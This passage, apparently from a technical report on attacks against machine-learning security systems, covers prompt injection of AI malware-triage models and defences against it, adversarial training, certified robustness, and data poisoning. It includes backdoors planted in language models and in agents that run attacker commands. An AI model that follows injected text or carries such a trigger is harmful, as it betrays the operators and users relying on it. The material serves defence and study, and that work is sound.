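The attacker needs access to the reviewers' channel, which limits the threat to dishonest moderators and people who have taken over moderators' accounts. If a platform also passes users' complaints or appeals to the model, many more people could attempt the attack. Telling the models to be careful reduced the effect but did not remove it.

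### Defences

Talos advises operators to treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. InjectDefuser does this by putting web content between labels that the attacker cannot predict and telling the model to ignore any instructions between them. It also checks that the model's answer has the required format. The extra processing took about 3 seconds of a 15-second analysis.

This defence works better against orders than against cover stories, because a cover story gives the model false evidence instead of telling it what to do. When Choi and colleagues warned Gemini that claims inside a file need checking, the number of files it judged benign fell from 29 of 35 to 15, so the attack still succeeded on 43% of the samples.

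In a stronger defence, ordinary software extracts the facts and the model judges them. The software first checks what it can, such as whether a program carries a valid digital signature from the company it names. The model receives these facts separately from the file's own claims, which the software has marked as verified, unverified or contradicted. Persuasive text in the file cannot change the result of a signature check. Choi and colleagues recommend this design but measured only the effect of the warning. InjectDefuser includes a simple version that looks up a brand's real web addresses, which helps only if its list of addresses is complete and current.

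Operators can also limit what a deceived model can do. The triage agent in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) could take only read-only actions, and the system logged all its decisions. The survey tested it on only six artificial alerts, too few to show how well such limits work under attack. Read-only access also doesn't prevent the most likely harm, since the agent can still advise closing a genuine alert. Pandey and Bhujang would bar a model from recommending inaction unless software can check the evidence. A simpler rule lets the model raise an alert's priority but never lower it. This blocks most of these attacks but gives up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

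Hidden text can be a warning sign, since ordinary programs have little reason to contain text addressed to an AI analyst. When Check Point tested a model on malware with an embedded instruction, the model flagged the file as malicious and identified the attempted prompt injection. Operators can also run a separate detector for injected instructions. *PromptShield* (2025) notes that they can retrain such a detector quickly when attackers change tactics.

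Making a model more suspicious can cause more false alarms. With InjectDefuser, Gemma wrongly flagged 25.2% of 250 legitimate websites, up from 6.5% with short instructions, although GPT-5's rate stayed below 2%. A filter that looks for injected instructions could also block security articles and training material that quote them.

None of these defences has faced a full adaptive attack in the studies described here. Koide and colleagues used messages written in advance, Pandey and Bhujang's attacker could not see the model's answers and try again, and Choi and colleagues fixed their cover story before the evaluation. A persistent attacker may therefore succeed more often than these studies measured. Choi and colleagues did reword their cover story during development, after some models recognised an earlier version as suspicious. Criminals can do the same in private if they have access to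 the same commercial model. Rewording will not get a file past a signature check or a rule that escalates every refusal. An attacker would have to steal a signing key to defeat the first, and deceive the next check as well to defeat the second.

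## Training and testing models to resist evasion

A signature check or an escalation rule limits the damage a deceived model can do. Defenders can also try to make the model itself harder to deceive, by training it on attacks or by restricting what it can learn. Many such defences do well in their inventors' tests and then fail against an attacker who has studied them.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training searches for parameters θ that keep a model's loss low on its training data. Adversarial training searches for parameters that keep the loss low even after an attacker has altered every example in the most damaging way available. This is called a min-max problem, because it puts a maximisation inside a minimisation:

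min over θ of Σ ( max over *x*′ in *P*(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x*′, θ), *y*) )

The sum runs over the training examples *x* with their correct labels *y*. *P*(*x*) is the set of altered versions that an attacker could make of *x*, and *f*(*x*′, θ) is the model's answer for one of them. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for an evasive input, and the outer minimum is the defender's response. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for real programs, so developers approximate it with a loop:

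1. Attack the current model with a batch of training files.
2. Give each altered file its correct label, so that disguised malware still counts as malware.
3. Update the model on the altered files, usually mixed with unaltered ones.
4. Attack the updated model and repeat.

Training the four-word spam filter from earlier on spam padded with "meeting" and "invoice" would shrink those words' weights towards zero, because they would now appear in the spam examples too. Attackers would then look for other good words.

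*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) brought this method to malware detection, where earlier studies had only retrained models on evasive examples. Its detector represented programs as lists of yes-or-no features. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes, using three white-box attacks. One replaces instructions with equivalent ones, another moves code elsewhere and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and the third appends computed bytes to the file.

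The main obstacle was producing enough attacked programs. Replacing instructions took over an hour per program, so one pass through the training data would have taken 31 years. Lucas and colleagues stopped each attack after a few rounds, sped up the code and ran more than 140 attacks at once, which cut the time to between one and ten days. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

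| Attack | Before | Best result after training on this attack | After training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced instructions | 26 | 6 | 13 |
| Moved code | 90 | 5 | 14 |
| Appended bytes | 84 | 30 | 21 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the original model caught 96% of unaltered malware, while the model trained on all three attacks caught 91% and so missed about twice as much. Training on stronger attacks was not always better. Detection of unaltered malware fell to 17% when the training files included some with 5% of extra bytes appended. Training on randomly moved code cut the success rate of the code-moving attack only from 90% to 78%, so random changes were a poor substitute for real attacks.

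Lucas and colleagues measured attack success on only 100 malicious programs, and MalConv is an old model. They also tested some file changes absent from training, such as renamed sections. The hardened model caught 49% of the altered programs, compared with 23% for the original.

### Training on unrealistic examples

Altering a program while keeping it working takes much longer than altering a list of its features. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) examined whether training a model on the altered feature lists, called unrealistic examples, could protect it from the altered programs, called realistic examples. For Windows malware, a realistic example took 45 seconds to make and an unrealistic one 0.002 seconds.

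The table gives the percentage of realistically attacked examples that each model classified correctly.

| Task | No adversarial training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets, attacked with synonyms | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Botnet traffic, attacked within traffic rules | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware, attacked as working files | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

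The results differ because the low-compute attacks resembled the realistic ones to different degrees. For botnet traffic, both attacks relied mostly on one feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so the model could learn which feature mattered even from impossible traffic. For malware, the low-compute attack changed nearly every feature slightly, while the realistic one made much larger changes in a different direction. Quadrupling the number of low-compute malware examples did not help.

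The perfect botnet score calls for some caution because the "realistic" attack there also changed features rather than packets. Before a long training run, a developer can still make a few realistic examples and check whether the less compute-intensive attack changes the same features by similar amounts.

### Attackers with new material

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely this protection depends on the attacks used in training. The study hardened seven Android detectors against attackers who insert code from harmless apps. Its own attack uses reinforcement learning to choose the pieces of code. After training on this attack, the detectors missed 9.9% of attacked malware on average. When they were trained instead on the older transplant attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, the new attack still succeeded 62.4% of the time. The older attack always chooses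 the piece that lowers the detector's score most, so the detectors had seen only a few of the possible ways to evade them.

McFadden and colleagues then trained the detectors on half of the available pieces of code. Attackers succeeded 8.7% of the time when they had only the same half, and 91.3% of the time when they had all the pieces. Harmless apps are free to download, so a real attacker can easily find code that the defender never used.

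Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, also found that training a detector against one kind of attack did not reliably protect it against another. Their Windows detector turns a program into an image. Training it on pixel changes made with PGD gave no consistent protection against an attack that reroutes function calls in the program. PGD evaded the detectors trained on rerouted programs every time.

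In one study, the most thorough training on rerouted programs cut the rerouting attack's success from 13% to 3%, but it reduced the detection of unaltered malware by 32% to 44% and took 76.8 times as long as ordinary training. A less intensive version, which attacked only the newest training files, cut the attack's success to 5% with little loss of detection. The extra protection from more adversarial training therefore does not always justify the lost detection and longer training, even against the attack it was designed for.

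### Spreading the weight

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks the defender can already carry out. A designer can instead restrict the model so that a whole type of change to the input no longer helps an attacker evade detection, or at least takes much more effort.

One restriction is to spread the weight over many features. In the four-word filter, "meeting" and "invoice" together lower the score by 1.7. If ten words shared that reduction equally, each would lower the score by 0.17. A spammer would then need nine of them instead of two to bring a score of +1.5 below zero.

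Sec-SVM, the hardened Android detector described earlier, follows this principle but can still be evaded. In *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), a white-box attacker could insert up to 100 pieces of harmless code into each app, and every malicious app that Sec-SVM had detected then got past it.

### Monotone models

A monotone model goes further, because adding content can never lower its score. If *S* is the set of features in a file and *o* is whatever the attacker adds, then

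*f*(*S* ∪ *o*) ≥ *f*(*S*)

The designer makes the four-word filter monotone by forbidding negative weights. "Prize" still adds 2.0 and "claim" 1.5, but "meeting" and "invoice" now add 0. The prize scam scores +1.5, and adding any number of good words cannot lower that score.

A monotone filter, however, cannot use evidence that an email is legitimate. Suppose an accounts department emails a colleague about a meeting to discuss the invoice for a prize that a customer wants to claim. The email contains all four words. The old filter scored it at −0.2 and delivered it, but the monotone filter scores it at +1.5 and blocks it. Raising the threshold enough to deliver this email would also let the scam through.

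Monotone detectors also raised more false alarms on PDF files. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), they wrongly flagged just under 2% of harmless files, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary neural network.

The features must also be monotone, meaning that adding content to a file never lowers their values. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that histograms, which record how often each value occurs, typically fail this requirement. If a suspicious byte value makes up 10% of a file, doubling the file's length with other bytes reduces its share to 5%. The paper also proves that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one with suitably processed features, so the difficulty is finding features that never decrease when content is added and still separate malware from ordinary software.

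Herzog and colleagues' detector, MalSets, is designed to reduce this drawback by learning such features. A neural network converts each string that describes an Android app, such as a permission or a web address, into a list of numbers. MalSets keeps the largest value in each position and adds these up with weights that cannot be negative. If two suspicious strings become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6), the largest values are (0.9, 0.6), and adding a harmless string with the values (0.3, 0.2) does not change them. If the detector averaged the values instead, the harmless string would lower them from (0.55, 0.35) to about (0.47, 0.30), and enough harmless strings would hide the suspicious ones.

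The next table compares detectors that are not under attack, using 30 months of Google Play apps. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alerts that are correct, and 100 is perfect.

| Type of detector | F1, unrestricted | F1, monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 |

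The white-box attack hid at least 96% of the malware that each unrestricted detector had caught. It hid nothing from the monotone ones.

Even so, the unrestricted version of MalSets may be the better choice if analysts keep correcting it. In another test, the attacker disguised every malicious app, and analysts labelled 400 apps each month for retraining. The unrestricted version scored 36.7, or 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep disguised apps away from the analysts. The monotone version stayed at 38.4. On a rough straight-line estimate, attackers would have to disguise between 55% and 85% of all malware before the monotone version scored higher.

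Monotonicity also protects only against additions. A spammer who changes "prize" to "pr1ze" removes the suspicious word, which lowers the score. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their threat model, so their result does not cover the language-model rewriting described earlier.

### Certified robustness

A certificate covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they stay within a stated limit. For a file *x* and a limit *r*, it guarantees that

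*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ whose distance from *x* is at most *r*

The certificate does not guarantee that *f*(*x*) is correct. If a detector wrongly passes a malicious file, the certificate guarantees only that the detector will also pass slightly different versions of that file.

Randomised smoothing is the usual way to get a certificate for a complicated model. The system makes many randomly altered copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes the majority verdict. With images, it adds random noise to the pixels. A small attack has little effect on the vote, because the attacked input and the original produce much the same mixture of copies. The harmful-content defence of December 2025 uses a similar idea when it averages the scores of several rewordings of a post.

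Adding noise to a program's byte values makes little sense, because numerically close bytes, such as 65 and 66, can have unrelated meanings. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes bytes at random instead. It measures the distance between two files by edit distance, the number of byte insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other.

A simplified calculation shows how the limit arises. Suppose the system deletes each byte with probability *p*, and the attacker has replaced *r* bytes. All of the replaced bytes disappear from a copy with probability *pʳ*, leaving it the same as if there had been no attack. The attack can therefore shift the vote by at most 1 − *pʳ*. If *p* is 0.99 and 99% of the copies of a malicious file look malicious, replacing 66 bytes cannot lower that share below 50.5%, so the file is still classified as malicious. With 67 bytes, the share could fall just below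 50%, so that verdict is no longer guaranteed.

A limit of 66 bytes would cover the 13-byte changes that fooled Gmail's file-type model, although attackers targeting that model can often change more than 1,000 bytes freely. The limit is far below the 300 KB or more of harmless content that attackers added to Windows programs in earlier tests. Even a 1% change to a 500,000-byte program is 5,000 bytes. To certify a change that large by the same calculation, the system would have to delete all but one byte in about 7,400 and judge the program from the remaining 67 or so.

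Monotone models offer a different guarantee. An attacker can't evade them by adding features to a malicious program, however many are added, but the guarantee doesn't cover removing features. Neither guarantee covers an attacker who rewrites most of a program.

### How defences fail under test

Most defences have not been proven to work, so confidence in them depends on which attacks people have tried. People often mistake gradient masking, described earlier, for robustness. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing it to the model. Changing a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 then has no effect on the score, so the measured slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The model is still as easy to fool as before, because an attacker can ignore the rounding when calculating the slope.

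*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which examined defences of this kind, recommends including an adaptive attack in every evaluation. The tester designs this attack after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, the tester must design a new attack.

The paper also recommends counting the best attack for each input, rather than the single attack that works best overall. Suppose one attack hides files 1 to 5 out of ten malicious files and another hides files 6 to 10. The detector catches half the files under either attack, but an attacker who can try both will get all ten through.

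Even adaptive attacks can be too weak to test a defence properly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticises one evaluation in which the adaptive attack did about as well as an attack that ignored the defence. Knowing the defence should almost always help, so the similar results suggested that the adaptive attack was badly designed. It averaged the results of several ineffective attacks, when averaging the gradient at every step would have been stronger. Evaluators can also check an attack by letting it change every feature without limit. The success rate should then reach 100%, because the attacker could copy a harmless file's features.

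Despite these warnings, many academic evaluations still use attacks that do not adapt to the defence being tested, according to Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences that protect language models against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to produce harmful content that its developer has forbidden. They adapted gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human-guided exploration to each defence. Their success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12, though the original evaluations of most of these defences had found rates near zero. They used considerable resources, and an ordinary criminal might give up sooner. But a near-zero rate against a fixed list of attack messages is still very weak evidence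 that a defence works, and the evidence for the defences for content-screening models described earlier is little better.

Attack success rates can also mislead because researchers usually calculate them only over the malware that a detector caught before the attack. Suppose detector A catches 90 of 100 malicious files and an attack hides 27 of those, a success rate of 30%. Detector B catches only 40, and the attack hides 4, a rate of 10%. Under attack, A still catches 63 files and B only 36, even though the rates make B look three times as robust. Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by attacking only malware that all the compared detectors had caught.

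### Time, class balance and drift

Even a test that uses a strong attack is misleading if its data are unlike what the detector will meet in use. Malware changes constantly. In the Windows collection that Li and colleagues used, between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. If a researcher shuffles several years of files and splits them at random, the detector can train on early members of a family that it would not yet have seen in use, and then be tested on their close relatives.

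McFadden and colleagues follow the rules of TESSERACT, a 2019 paper by Pendlebury and colleagues on bias in malware testing. Every training file must be older than every test file, and the test data must contain a realistic share of malware, which for Android apps is about 10%. Herzog and colleagues also apply the time rule when choosing features, citing a 2022 guide by Arp and colleagues to machine learning in computer security. A feature list built from all years of data would include web addresses that criminals registered only after the training period.

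Class balance matters because a test with too much malware understates the share of alerts that are false in practice, where false alarms overwhelm analysts. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and flags 2% of harmless files. In a test with equal numbers of each, 98% of its alerts are correct, but only 31% are correct when malware makes up 1% of the files.

Time has just as large an effect. McFadden and colleagues' seven detectors averaged an F1 score of 80.4 in the first month after training, but only 26.7 over three years. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period did not occur in the training year, and a detector with a fixed list of features cannot use new strings.

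Detectors therefore need regular retraining, which can undo adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The average F1 score rose from 29.5 to 47.9, but attack success also rose, from 0.1% to 19.4%. When they included apps modified to evade detection in each update, attack success was 0.6% and F1 reached 49.0. The attackers in this test kept the tactics they had learned at the start, so the results show how quickly robustness fades but understate how often attackers could succeed with new tactics.

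### What a robustness claim should report

- The attacker's knowledge and permitted changes, described as changes to real files, posts or packets, and whether they include removals.
- The detection rate on unaltered malicious objects and the false-alarm rate, at the same threshold as the results under attack.
- The share of all malicious objects caught under attack, alongside the attack success rate.
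- The best result for each object over several attacks, at least one of them designed against this defence, with the queries and computing time spent.
- Results against kinds of change that were absent from training.
- The dates of the training and test data, the share of malicious objects, and the robustness that remains after each routine update.
- For a certificate, the size of its limit next to the size of the changes that known attacks make.

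## Poisoning the training data

Detectors need regular retraining, which exposes them to poisoning because much of the new training data comes from attackers or from people whom attackers can influence. For example, a malware detector has to learn from recent malware, which criminals write.

| Model | New training data | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Incoming mail | Users who press "spam" or "not spam" |
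| Malware detector | Files that anyone can submit to a shared feed | The verdicts of several antivirus products |
| Network anomaly detector | Recent traffic | None, as the detector treats most traffic as normal |
| Fraud detector | Recent payments | Customers' complaints, often weeks late |
| Moderation model | Recent posts | Users' reports and moderators' decisions |
| Language model | Web pages | None, apart from automatic quality filters |

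Availability poisoning causes a model to make so many errors that its owner stops using it. Targeted poisoning causes errors on a particular input, such as one email. A backdoor causes errors only when the input contains the attacker's trigger.

### How 500 messages change a word's meaning to a filter

Many spam filters of the early 2000s gave each word a spam probability. If *S* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *H* is the share of legitimate messages that contain it, the probability is

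*S* / (*S* + *H*)

Suppose the word "tender" occurs in 10 of a building firm's last 1,000 spam messages and in 200 of its last 1,000 legitimate ones. Its spam probability is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 0.05, so the word is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. A rival then sends the firm 500 spam messages containing "tender". The firm labels them as spam and retrains its filter. The word now occurs in 510 of 1,500 spam messages, or 34%, and its spam probability is 0.34/(0.34 + 0.20), or about 0.63.

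A word that used to help legitimate messages about tenders get through the filter now counts slightly against them. The firm correctly labelled the 500 messages as spam. The scores of other words hardly change. For example, the score of a word that occurred in 400 of the original spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones would fall from 0.98 to 0.96.

### Early tests on spam filters

People working on spam were already arguing about "Bayesian poisoning" in 2004, but they mostly meant adding innocuous words to spam to evade a filter. Graham-Cumming's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed the evidence, including tests on the filter POPFile that he had presented in 2004. Adding random words got only 0.04% of the altered messages delivered. He then sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each containing a remote image that revealed whether the message had arrived, and trained a second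 filter on the results. This produced a small set of words that could get spam through, but the user could have defeated the attack by turning off remote images.

Graham-Cumming's 2006 article also tested real poisoning, on a filter that automatically retrained on its own classifications. He fed it extra spam messages, each containing one random eight-letter word, which lowered the spam probability of every genuine spam word. After 341,700 of these messages, the filter caught just under 97% of ordinary spam, down from 99.80%. The attack got 101 spam messages delivered, using about 3,400 extra messages for each.

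Blocking legitimate mail was much easier. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 study at Dalhousie University in Canada that added common English words to spam. The share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

### Making SpamBayes unusable

In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed how an attacker could poison the training data of SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 words in a message to classify it as legitimate, spam or "unsure". The attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and the victim always labelled the attack messages as spam.

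A "dictionary attack" fills each message with as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. When 1% of about 10,000 training messages came from the attacker, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. Longer lists are better for the attacker because adding a word never lowers another word's spam score, and raising a word's spam score never makes a message look more legitimate.

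The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. A defender who checked message length would notice them at once.

A "focused attack" needs fewer words because it aims to block one expected email. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who tries to stop a customer from receiving rival bids by sending spam containing the rivals' names and products. The researchers added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, SpamBayes no longer classified 60% of the target emails as legitimate. With 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed correctly, the figure was 32%. The rest of the victim's mail arrives as usual, so the victim has little reason to suspect an attack.

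### A two-level problem

Against a filter that counts words, an attacker can work out the best poison with little calculation. With most other models, the effect of one training example depends on all the others. The attacker then faces an optimisation problem with two levels:

max over *P* of *L*(*V*, θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, θ)

*D* is the clean training data, *P* is the poison and θ is the model's parameters. At the lower level, the defender trains the model as usual, finding the parameters θ\* with the smallest loss on the clean and poisoned data together. At the upper level, the attacker chooses *P* to make the resulting model's loss on *V* as large as possible. For availability poisoning, *V* is a broad sample of ordinary objects. For targeted poisoning it is one email, and for a backdoor it is a set of malicious files that carry the trigger.

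The difficulty is that the attacker seems to have to retrain the model to test each possible *P*. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), found a shortcut for support vector machines. The boundary of such a model depends only on the training points that lie close to it or on the wrong side of it. If the attacker moves a poison point slightly, the influence of these points changes smoothly, and a set of linear equations gives the change without retraining. The attacker can therefore calculate which way to move the poison point to do the most damage:

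1. Copy a point from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Calculate the direction of movement that raises the loss on *V* fastest.
3. Move the point a small step in that direction and update the model.
4. Repeat until further steps add almost nothing.

According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), a single point made in this way raised the error rate on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. This is a worst case, because the attacker chose the point's label and knew both the learning algorithm and the training data. Biggio and colleagues call knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, although an attacker could collect similar data instead. Their first demonstration also had only 25 training points in each class, and one point matters far more in a set that small than in one with millions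 of examples.

An attacker who can change existing labels can poison the training data without adding new points. Ramirez and colleagues describe an attack that flipped the most damaging labels and multiplied the error rate on a spam dataset by 4.5. The attacker again had full knowledge of the model and its data.

### Changing what counts as normal

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when something differs too much from it. Attackers can poison it gradually without setting off an alarm.

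Suppose a detector raises an alarm when an hour's traffic is more than 20 units above the average of the last 100 hours. The average starts at 100, so the limit is 120. An attacker adds just enough traffic to reach the limit every hour. After one hour the average is 100.2 and the limit is 120.2. After 93 hours the limit has passed 150, so the attacker can send traffic that would have caused an alarm on the first day. The same shift would take about 350 hours if the detector averaged all of its past data, and a longer payment history slows a card thief in the same way.

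*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives the best attack on detectors of this general type and limits on how far that attack can move them. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the smallest number of poison samples an attacker would need against three other common methods, so that defenders can judge whether a detector is worth using under attack.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examines a more complicated detector for large networks. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the main ways in which traffic on the network's links varies together, and treats any other variation as suspicious. An attacker who plans to flood one route can first add irregular extra traffic there, so that the detector learns to treat variation on that route as normal. In the paper's "boiling frog" version, the attacker adds slightly more traffic each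 week, and each retraining makes the next increase look less unusual.

### Missed fraud as training data

A missed fraud counts as legitimate until the customer complains, so it can also poison the bank's detector. Paladini and colleagues (2023) tested such an attack using data from two real banks. Their attacker used a substitute model to choose fraudulent payments that the bank's detector would probably miss. The missed payments entered the training set labelled as legitimate, and retraining moved the detector's boundary so that similar frauds were more likely to pass. The attack worked even when the attacker knew very little about the bank's system.

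The thief does no extra work to poison the model, because the fraudulent payments themselves become mislabelled training data. The attack depends on how quickly victims report the fraud. If a customer reports it before the next retraining, the bank can correct the label and use the payment to train the detector to catch similar ones.

### Backdoors in malware detectors

Security companies need tens or hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a good malware detector, and they get many of them from shared feeds. Anyone can submit a file to such a feed, and several antivirus products then label it. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer et al., 2020) showed that an attacker who controls the submitted files but not their labels can plant a backdoor in the detector.

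Severi and colleagues describe an attacker who gives harmless programs the same unusual combination of features, such as a particular number of sections. Antivirus products correctly label these programs as harmless. A detector trained on them learns that the combination is a sign of a harmless program, and the attacker later adds it to malware. They chose the features using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushes a model's verdict towards "malicious" or "harmless".

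They tested two Windows malware detectors, one made of decision trees and one a neural network, trained on 600,000 programs. The table shows how much trigger-carrying malware the poisoned detectors still caught, as a percentage of what a clean detector had caught.

| What the attacker could change | Poisoned share of training data | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any features | 1% | Under 3 | 5 |
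| 17 features that are easy to change in real files | 1% | 56 | 41 |
| The same 17, with values chosen to blend in | 1% | 83 | 85 |

In the first row, the trigger has 8 features for the trees and 32 for the network. The detectors' accuracy on ordinary files barely changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the backdoor.

The gap between the first two rows shows how much less effective the attack is when it has to work on real programs, where most of the 2,351 features were too hard to set to a chosen value. Severi and colleagues also ran altered files in a sandbox. Every harmless program they managed to alter kept its harmless label, but only 61% to 66% of the altered malware still worked. An attacker can discard the broken files and use the rest. In tests on other file types, detection of malware carrying the trigger fell to 21% for PDF files with 1.5% of the data poisoned, and to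 43% for Android apps with 2% poisoned.

The attacker in these tests needed to know which features the detector used and had to supply 6,000 of the 600,000 training files, or 1%. For a company that trains on 100 million files, 1% would be a million, and somebody might notice that many similar submissions. The threat to a large company therefore depends on whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of files. Severi and colleagues did not test which of these is true, but researchers have since tested it on language models.

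### False reports and borrowed verdicts

Attackers can also poison a model by influencing the people who label its data. Suppose a platform has 1,000 recent posts that mention a minority group by name, of which 30 are abusive. A hostile campaign reports 300 of the harmless posts. If the platform treats every reported post as abusive when it retrains the model, 33% of the posts that mention the group are labelled abusive instead of 3%. The model will then tend to remove posts that mention the group, including those by members of the group. If moderators review the reports and reject nine out of ten false ones, the share is still 6%, twice what it should be.

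Attackers can also use ratings to protect harmful content. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly reported large amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He said Google had seen at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but did not say how much spam, if any, got through because of them.

The evidence about VirusTotal, the shared file-scanning service, is more mixed. MITRE ATLAS lists a 2020 case in which the security company McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports of one ransomware family (ransomware is malware that locks files and demands payment). Someone had used a code-rewriting tool to make many variants of one file and uploaded them to VirusTotal within a short time. Some variants could not run, but scanners still assigned them to the ransomware family. The uploads are documented, but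 the uploader's identity and purpose are unknown, and the case does not show that any detector became less accurate.

In 2015 Reuters reported that two former employees accused the Russian security company Kaspersky of adding malicious code to common harmless files and submitting them anonymously to VirusTotal, so that competitors' products would flag the harmless originals. Kaspersky denied the accusation, which remains unproven. The weakness that such an attack would exploit is better established. In a public experiment that Reuters also described, Kaspersky declared ten harmless files malicious on VirusTotal to show that competitors copied its verdicts. Within about ten days, as many as 14 companies were also flagging the files.

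### 250 documents

Language models learn from far more text than anyone can check. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison because they train on the most text.

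In one study, researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

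A likely explanation is that two effects roughly cancel out. A larger model trains on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but it also needs fewer examples to learn something. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a model would obey harmful requests after a trigger, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

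The result has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made a model approve malicious files might need more examples. The largest model tested was also small by 2026 standards. Further training on clean text weakened another backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. Most importantly, the researchers did not test whether a backdoor would survive the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into a product.

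### Backdoors after clean training

Two later studies found that some backdoors survive further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compared several ways of planting a backdoor in models that their users then fine-tuned twice. Backdoors planted by one ordinary method kept up to 91% of their effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. Those planted by a method that used gradients to choose a more durable trigger kept nearly all their effect at every size tested.

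In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain three models. They then used three further stages of training, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice, which could give the attacker control of the computer. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur on that company's computers without any action by the attacker. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

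| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

An agent with only an 8% chance of producing the command on each try would produce it at least once in 32 tries about 93% of the time. Hu and colleagues defend counting one success in 32 tries because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

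Poisoned documents that stated the rule as if it were a technical fact worked much better than sample conversations that showed the agent following it. With the file-path trigger, sample conversations succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts for the largest model. A filter that searches web text for suspicious conversations would therefore miss the more dangerous documents.

The study does not show that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor of this kind. Poisoning 0.1% of the text took roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, and this figure comes from a single training run. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the training data grows.

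### Getting poison into the training text

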